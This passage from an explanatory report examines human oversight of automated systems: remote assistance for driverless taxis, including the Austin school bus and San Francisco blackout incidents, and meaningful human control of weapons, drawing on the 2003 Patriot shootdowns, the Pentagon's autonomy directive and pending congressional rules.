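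Suppose a drone warns its operator 60 seconds before it will enter closed airspace. She takes 25 seconds to understand the warning and decide what to do, and sending the command and turning the drone take another 10. With one drone, she has 25 seconds to spare. If she first has to spend 30 seconds dealing with another drone, she needs 65 seconds, and the first drone enters the airspace.

The important result is how often operators need more time than they have. As with takeover times in cars, an average is not enough, and testers should count an operator who never responds as a failure.

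#### Check that the override takes effect

A test that stops timing when the operator presses the button measures only her response. The tester also has to check that the drone turned away, the truck stopped or the munition broke off its attack. The command may arrive too late or not at all, or the software may carry it out and then return to its original plan a few seconds later. If the operator wants to stop six trucks, the button may stop only the one on her screen.

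Testers should run these checks under the jamming, delays and faults likely in service. If only 40% of commands get through, the catch rate in the earlier example falls from 69% to 29%, however good the operator is. Testers should also check what happens after the override, because a stop that is safe on a road might put a truck in serious danger on a railway crossing.

The army or company should set its pass marks before the test, with separate limits for missed errors and wrongful overrides. It should repeat the test after any major software update. If the new version is more accurate, the tolerable rate of wrongful overrides is lower, and the system may also make different mistakes. An operator who was a useful check on the old version may therefore do more harm than good.

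## Designing driverless vehicles around their remote staff

Driverless taxis depend on remote staff. When a car's software cannot interpret a situation on the road, it can send a question to an employee at a desk, perhaps in another country. The employee usually can't steer the car, but the answer can change what the car does. The car's autonomy level doesn't show how much it relies on this help, because a Level 4 taxi stays at Level 4 whether it sends one question a month or one a minute.

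Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, and Waymo replied first, on 17 February, and Tesla last, on 26 March.

### One request for help

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

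Waymo described the procedure behind such requests in its letter to Markey. The software sends a question when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently proceed. It goes to an available agent with the right certification. Some requests are simple checks on whether the car is empty or clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a general pool and takes the next question, probably from a different car. Agents don't watch any car continuously, so they have to understand each new scene within seconds.

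Companies give their remote staff different information. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the software's planned actions. Motional's staff see the view from outside cameras and the software's proposed plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

Waymo has given two accounts of what a car does while it waits for a remote agent to answer. It told Markey that the software keeps making its own decisions and settles the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. But in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that cars with a question about a dark traffic light wait until an agent responds. Both accounts can be true if the software needs an answer to only some questions. A late answer does no harm unless the car has to wait for it, in which case the car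 can block a junction.

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on his investigation, argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on this. Software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The Austin incident fits a narrower criticism, that software has little basis for rejecting an answer when its query was about a fact it was unsure of.

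Markey also asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had given her outdated information. The NTSB's account doesn't settle either question, but it shows she was in Michigan, so a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates it. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff may drive vehicles remotely.

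Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when an employee takes control, and the employee can drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for its own field staff or a first responder.

The speed limit is sensible. At 10 mph, a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If the video reaches the employee 150 milliseconds late, she takes a second to react, and her command takes another 150 milliseconds to arrive, the car travels almost six metres before it starts to brake. At 30 mph, it would travel more than 17. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in its original letter to the companies, cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made people drive worse. Tesla gave no figures for its delays, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its cars.

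Remote driving is a security risk, since an attacker might take over any connection that can steer a car. Aurora says that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of its trucks. But a car that only takes advice may refuse to move, and someone then has to go and get it. If it is blocking an ambulance, driving it slowly to the kerb by remote control is probably safer than a long wait. Low-speed remote driving is therefore a reasonable way to recover a stuck car, provided that the company tests it under realistic connection delays and reports each use.

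The boundary between advice and driving is also less clear than the companies suggest. To get a stopped car off a fast road, a Waymo agent can use a tool that prompts the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't consider this remote driving and says it has used the tool only in training. May Mobility's staff can't steer, but they can approve manoeuvres outside the car's "pre-approved driving behavior". Giving that approval is more than advising, because the car would not otherwise make the manoeuvre.

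### What the companies disclosed

The companies gave Markey's office different amounts of detail. The delays in this table are for sending information one way.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
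| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's report criticises Waymo for using overseas staff, whose connections have longer delays and who hold Philippine rather than US driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and that distance has little effect on delay. By Waymo's own figures, the median delay is a tenth of a second longer for overseas staff, but this matters little when they are giving advice. If an agent takes ten seconds to study a scene and answer, even a half-second round trip to the Philippines is less than 5% of the total time. Markey's report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how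 much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Some vehicles would have been parked or charging, so each agent had fewer working cars to help. The 70 include the team that deals with crashes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which suggests more attention than Waymo says they give.

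These figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride could use at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average, even if agents never paused between requests. The cars drive four million miles a week, or ten miles per ride, including the empty driving between passengers. At an average of 20 mph, ten miles takes half an hour. Agents could therefore attend to a car for at most about 6% of its time on the road, which is good evidence that they aren't secretly driving it.

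But 1.8 minutes is also enough time for ten questions of ten seconds each, so the ratio of cars to agents can't show whether a typical car needs help once a week or ten times a ride. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

Waymo said it refused because the figure would help its competitors and because the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, since many requests turn out not to need an answer. May Mobility said that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so their figures could mislead. These are better arguments for publishing requests by type, with common definitions, than for publishing nothing. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that its software got better at getting around such obstacles, but not whether it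 needs less help overall.

Waymo's crash figures measure whether its software and staff together get passengers home safely, which is what passengers care about, so the figures are valid even if the staff's help is hidden. Hidden help becomes a problem when a company expands or when many cars need help at once. A company that grows from 3,000 cars to 30,000 will need about 700 agents on duty instead of 70 if each car still needs help as often. A regulator can't tell whether the company has enough agents without knowing how often its cars request help.

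### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

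Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, and the cars handled the outage well for several hours. At about 5 pm, they began sending far more confirmation requests than normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), gives a similar number. Both figures appear to be counts of stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing reports that 829 of its cars operated in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and after the others, people had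 to retrieve it. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a queue can stop so many cars. Suppose 400 cars are in the dark area, and each sends a question after every two minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, they would send 200 questions a minute. An agent takes 20 seconds to answer, so 30 available agents can answer only 90 a minute. The queue therefore grows until only 180 cars are moving, since 180 cars send 90 questions a minute. The other 220 are stopped, and each stop lasts almost two and a half minutes.

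To keep up, the company would need almost twice as many agents. If the software sent a fifth as many questions, the original 30 could easily manage. Waymo has taken this second approach. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce their questions about dark traffic lights. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these questions. Both are good responses to a power cut, but they may not help in an emergency that leads cars to send different questions. After an earthquake, for instance, cars might meet cracked roads and fallen bricks at the same time, and the company would again need many agents.

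City dispatchers, like the cars, had to wait for Waymo's staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department told a hearing in March 2026 that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters reach them.

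Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address. That is hard to accept after an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. The cars' caution may have prevented crashes at the dark junctions, but the company also has to consider the people its cars block.

### Advice from people, or dependence on them

The companies say that the car drives itself and remote staff only advise it. Zoox says its software can operate fully without a connection to staff and can pull over by itself. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request. On this view, staff make the service smoother, but safety does not depend on them.

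Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who helped extend the fan-out formula to include waiting time, instead sees the power cut as showing a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

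The companies are right about the driving, in the sense that remote staff don't steer or brake to avoid a pedestrian. But a taxi service also has to keep junctions clear, and in San Francisco this failed when the remote staff were too busy. Cummings's conclusion therefore holds even if every car drives well on its own. A regulator that checks only the driving software will miss the number of remote agents, the design of their screens and the company's plan for a surge.

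Staff also do work that the driving software does not. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Somebody has to do this after a crash, and the car may have no passenger, or one who is hurt or a child.

### Laws that give duties to people

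Some laws now specify who must do this work. They still apply to a particular category of vehicle, but much of their content concerns people and companies.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, its software must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must also contact the passengers if the vehicle makes an emergency stop. The software must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has ordered it.

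The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between journeys with and without a responsible person on board. A "user-in-charge" sits where she can reach the controls. She is not liable for how the car drives itself, but she must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and she keeps duties such as making sure the car is insured. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. A separate authorised company is responsible for how the car drives. The government has aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

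The German law gives duties to a named person, while the British one puts more of the burden on a company. Both approaches can be useful, but an individual agent has little control over her workload. If she makes a mistake because she has ten seconds to answer and 50 cars are waiting, the company that chose those numbers should bear most of the responsibility.

American states have made narrower rules. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law. Since May 2026, it has also required companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without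 a driver, and to have a plan for how first responders should deal with their vehicles. According to Markey's original letter, Florida was the only state that required remote staff to be in the United States.

No federal standards covered this work when Markey published his report. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, delays and reporting. Neither the wrong answer in Austin nor the queue in San Francisco gives much support to a rule about location, though such a rule is easy to check. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its agents' location had played no part in the power-cut problems. Markey's proposed reporting rules would do more to show whether a company can cope with a surge.

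California's 30-second limit for answering calls is better because an inspector can test it by phoning the company. But a company could comply by having an employee answer at once, even if that employee can't move the car. A stronger rule would also limit the time from a firefighter's call until her route is clear.

### What to require of a design

The question in Austin, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", was badly worded for a yes-or-no answer, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A better screen would have a separate question for each and an "I can't tell" option that would keep the car where it was. It would also replay the last few seconds of video, because a flashing light can be dark in a still picture. If the agent answers that the signals are off while the car's sensors detect an extended stop arm, the software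 should send the question to a second agent. Waiting behind a parked bus delays the car by a minute, but wrongly passing a bus that is letting off children could kill one of them.

Companies should base staffing on how many cars could need help at once, not on an average day. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Regulators could require this of every company, with a limit set in advance. Under the invented numbers above, 30 agents can just keep up with 210 cars in a blackout, so the company would have to start sending cars away well before the 400th arrived. Calls from first responders need separate staff, because otherwise a surge in requests for help from cars can delay a firefighter who wants a car moved.

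Companies should also use tests to justify their shift schedules. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. The letters don't show which arrangement produces fewer mistakes, and the answer may depend on how often requests arrive.

Remote assistance systems should limit the age of the information behind each answer, not just the network delay. An agent's answer that a lane is clear may arrive in a tenth of a second but be based on a picture that is eight seconds old. Each answer should include the time of the picture and expire after a few seconds, or sooner if the car detects a change. Remote driving also needs a strict limit on network delay, and the car should stop by itself if the connection gets worse.

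A car should also have somewhere to stop if remote staff don't answer. Where it can, the software should request help before the car reaches the junction, while there is still somewhere to pull over. If no answer comes within a set time, the car should leave the traffic lane. The company must test this with many cars, because 50 may head for the same stretch of kerb. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, and that staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately. Staff need a map of all the stopped cars and a way to move them in order. Firefighters need a simple way to move a car themselves when nobody answers.

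Finally, companies should report how many requests their cars make per 1,000 miles, how many of these leave a car waiting for an answer, and how often the answer changes what the car does. They should publish the longest waits as well as the average, along with each use of remote driving and each wrong answer that led to an unsafe or illegal manoeuvre. California already defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each case. Expert review of a random sample of a few hundred stops would give a regulator a fair estimate of how often help was necessary, at much lower cost.

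## Designing weapons that people can control

In a planned air strike, people make most of the important decisions before the aircraft takes off. The pilot who releases the bomb may have little to add, even though she is one of the last people who could stop the attack. Anyone who wants people to control an autonomous weapon therefore has to consider the whole process of choosing and attacking a target, because improving the operator's controls will not fix a bad decision made during planning.

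### A strike from objective to damage assessment

Merel Ekelhof, who has discussed targeting with more than 50 practitioners, describes one airstrike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. An F-16 attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The jet carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

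| Stage | What people decide | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commanders decide what the attack should achieve | Nothing |
| Choosing the target | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the compound | Nothing |
| Planning the attack | Staff estimate the harm to civilians and recommend bombs and aim points | Nothing |
| Briefing | Staff decide how much the pilot needs to know | Studies the target description, coordinates and weather |
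| Find, fix and track | Usually nothing new, because the compound can't move | Flies to the area and relies on the aircraft's systems, since she can't see the compound |
| Target | Commanders have usually settled whether she needs further permission | Makes sure the aircraft has the coordinates |
| Engage | The pilot decides to release the bomb | Presses the switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it |
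| Assess | Staff judge the damage, often with information from other sources | Reports what she could observe |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or works out whether attacking it is legal. If the intelligence staff had mistaken a hospital for a barracks, she would probably not find out. She trusts her superiors to have checked the target, the computer to pick the moment of release, and the bomb to reach the coordinates.

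Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. The group argues that someone who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation, has no real control. By that standard, the F-16 pilot may not control her own bomb. Ekelhof thinks it may be better to ask whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions, because control is distributed among many people at different stages. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argues that any analysis of meaningful human control should centre on military targeting practices.

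Her strike is an easy case for this view because the compound does not move and staff have time to study it. When a target appears unexpectedly, a pilot already in the air may get only a few details by radio, and sometimes does not even know what kind of target it is. Her part in keeping the attack legal may also be quite different.

### How far a plan can reach

Planners control nearly everything about a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates, but less about a weapon that searches for its own target. Roorda (2015) nevertheless concludes in *NATO's Targeting Process* that armed forces could lawfully use such weapons in many situations, if they followed targeting steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use each weapon.

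This is convincing where little can change between the decision and the attack. But suppose staff approve the compound as a target on Monday, families move into it on Wednesday to escape shelling nearby, and the bomb hits it on Thursday as planned. Several people took part in the decision, but nobody was assigned to check the target again. Distributed control needs a person who checks for changes until the last practical moment and has the authority to cancel the attack.

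The number of people involved is also a poor measure of how well they check a target. A second check adds little if it relies on the first, as with the supply truck's software and its operator. If four people review a target and the last three assume that the first did the work properly, those three catch no further mistakes.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a mistake of this kind in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, because a machine can't infer whether a child by the roadside is playing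 or planting a bomb. His story is good evidence that experienced people make serious mistakes under pressure, but it can't show whether a machine would have made more.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where fewer things can cause errors. But some of the best-documented mistakes with a highly automated weapon happened in the air.

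### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He explains that Patriot operates lower down, where objects are harder to tell apart, and that the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its approach after using the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, because people could not manage those engagements step by step in the time available. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act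 on it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed it was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but its training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

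Identification had failed too. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery could also have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of air traffic. The inquiry listed this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the soldiers had no direct link to their headquarters, not that a machine was choosing its own targets.

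The inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Although the two figures may be measured from different moments, the difference matters because a crew might manage to contact the neighbouring battery in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

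Commanders responded by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby as an extra safeguard, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In the failure Hawley describes, radio interference made the computer report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

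The same word meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other. The officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. A better control would have kept the two steps separate, or at least warned him that the next launcher to become ready would fire.

#### What the numbers show

Patriot did very well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005) reports that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused damage. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same period, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If each unit had one chance to misclassify each flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for error (60 × 41,000). Even an error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistakes.

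Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft, or about one in 20,000 of all flights. A pilot deciding whether to fly might care more about the rate per flight, but the operator needs the rate per engagement, because it is closer to the chance that the "missile" on her screen is a friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, even a very accurate alarm can be a poor reason to shoot.

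The Board recommended more operator involvement, along with better identification and communication. More involvement helps only if operators have the skills to use it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In 2006, soldiers tested new Patriot software written to fix many of the problems, and Hawley found that mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common.

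Requiring human approval can also make a weapon useless. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

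In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems like Patriot and examined well-known failures, including the shooting down of an airliner in January 2020. According to Bode's university page, they concluded that decades of building and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations. They worry that governments will treat this reduced control as an acceptable precedent for other weapons.

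The practice is widespread. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. Patriot also fits the argument well, because its operators went from firing missiles to monitoring a computer that fired them. According to Hawley, officials claimed to meet an American requirement for "positive human control" even when that meant little more than having someone at the console.

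Famous failures can show how control breaks down, but not how often, or whether less automated systems would have killed fewer people. Mistakes also still happen on ships with large crews. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, as Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, though both aviators ejected safely. Bode and Watts's argument about precedent is more persuasive. When defending against ballistic missiles, a government may have no alternative to relying on an operator who has ten seconds and trusts the system. If it accepts that as human control, it could easily accept the same for a weapon that attacks trucks, even though it has alternatives there.

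### Reasons and responsibility

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control by two conditions, neither of which requires a person to press a button. First, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the facts that bear on them. Second, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it and who understands both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for the results.

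The Tornado case fails the first condition. The aircraft was friendly, which was an excellent reason not to fire, but this could not affect the decision because the transponder was silent, the battery lacked the other codes, and the crew could not see headquarters' picture of the sky. It is doubtful that the case meets the second condition either. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that operator training did not cover it. The operators in the control station therefore did not understand the fault, and they had learned to trust the computer.

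A weapon can meet this definition with nobody watching it, if people have arranged its use so that it still responds to the relevant reasons, while a weapon with an operator can fail to meet it. The definition is therefore a better guide for designers than a rule about who operates which controls. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold. Every weapon responds to some reasons and not others, so someone still has to decide which reasons a particular weapon need not respond to.

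Article 36's approach is more concrete. One of its requirements is that the operator and planners know about the area of the attack, the purpose of the mission and why the software has suggested a particular object as a target. An inspector could check whether a screen shows all of this.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons turns its vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into design requirements. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack as its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Firlej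 and Taeihagh point out that this last rule brings direct human control back into a policy that is otherwise mostly about design.

Under the rule, a weapon that has lost its radio link has to stop if the attack is no longer going as intended, because it can't ask for instructions. But a commander may have intended it to keep searching without a link, in which case it can continue as long as it stays within the limits she set.

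Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Two reviews are sensible because the first can catch a bad concept before the Pentagon has spent billions on it. Hawley's experience suggests that the second should also examine the crew, because Patriot's reviewers tended to treat operators' mistakes as training problems that could be fixed later.

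### Six choices for one weapon

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to destroy rocket launchers that hide in woods near the front. The munition's software finds a launcher and sends the operator a picture, and the munition begins to dive. The attack goes ahead unless she cancels it. The settings in this table are invented.

| Choice | Possible setting | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
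| Area | One wood of four square kilometres that a surveillance drone has just searched | Launchers that have left the wood |
| Duration | Four minutes of searching | Launchers that stay hidden for longer |
| Target type | One model of launcher, with its rockets raised to fire | Launchers on the move |
| Display | The live picture, the age of the surveillance, the time left to cancel and the effect of each command | Room for other information |
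| Abort | Every dive starts at least 1,500 metres from the target | Some surprise, and some munitions that the enemy shoots down |
| Lost link | Stop searching, break off any dive and crash unarmed in an empty field | Most attacks where the enemy is jamming |

The surveillance determines the time limit. Suppose the drone found no civilians within ten kilometres of the wood. A car travelling at 60 km/h could reach the wood ten minutes later. If the munition takes six minutes to fly there, it has four minutes to search before the commander's information is out of date. The clock should start when the surveillance ends. If it started at launch, a three-minute delay before launch would give a car three more minutes to arrive unnoticed.

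The distance at which the dive starts determines whether the operator has time to use the abort button. At 75 metres a second, a dive from 1,500 metres lasts 20 seconds. If the munition can't pull away in the last three seconds and the command takes one second to arrive, the operator has 16 seconds to look at the picture and decide. From 600 metres, she would have four seconds. The weapon would have the same abort button and the same class under the directive in both cases.

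The designer can check whether the choices fit together by listing the reasons that should stop an attack and asking who or what would detect each one.

| Reason to call off the attack | While the link works | If the munition carried on without a link |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian car drives into the wood | The operator might see it | Nobody would notice, but the time limit makes it unlikely |
| The "launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes | The software or the operator might notice | Only the software might notice |
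| The launcher's crew is surrendering | The operator might see it | Nobody would notice |
| A ceasefire has begun | Headquarters can tell the operator | Nobody could tell the munition, but it stops searching within four minutes |

The last column shows what the army would accept if it changed the lost-link setting so that jamming could not defeat the munition. The limits on area and time would still restrict where and when the munition could attack, but they would not protect a crew trying to surrender. Better software might not help much, since surrender can look like many other things. An army might reasonably use the munition without a link against an uncrewed radar but not against a vehicle with people in it.

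Choosing target types involves the same trade-off the British inquiry found in Patriot's software. Narrow criteria protect friends and civilians who resemble the enemy, but they miss equipment the programmers did not expect.

### The 2026 doctrine and the bills in Congress

The US military approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it. The doctrine describes current systems as having a "human in the loop" who initiates actions, and foresees future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

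The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their areas, whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not quite contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter on AI is about the future. But the promise is weak, because the Pentagon chooses which decisions are critical and the directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

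The Pentagon has since moved faster on buying the weapons than on publishing rules for them. Its revised directive was due in early September but does not seem to have appeared. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, the National Law Review reports. The next day, the Army's acting secretary told the service to speed up work on several autonomous systems, including weapons and combat vehicles, so that units have them by the 2028 fiscal year.

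Congress may set some rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give their controllers enough information to monitor them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban their use in choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

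The records and the reports of near misses may be the most valuable parts of the committee's draft. Soldiers told stories of Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, and collecting such reports properly might have persuaded the Army to listen to Hawley before 2003. The rules on testing look less secure because they depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not meant to stop autonomous weapons.

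All of this could still change. In early October, Congress had not yet settled the final bill, and the National Law Review noted that only the Senate's version included the committee's plan for a robotics command.

### Too fast to supervise, too many to blame

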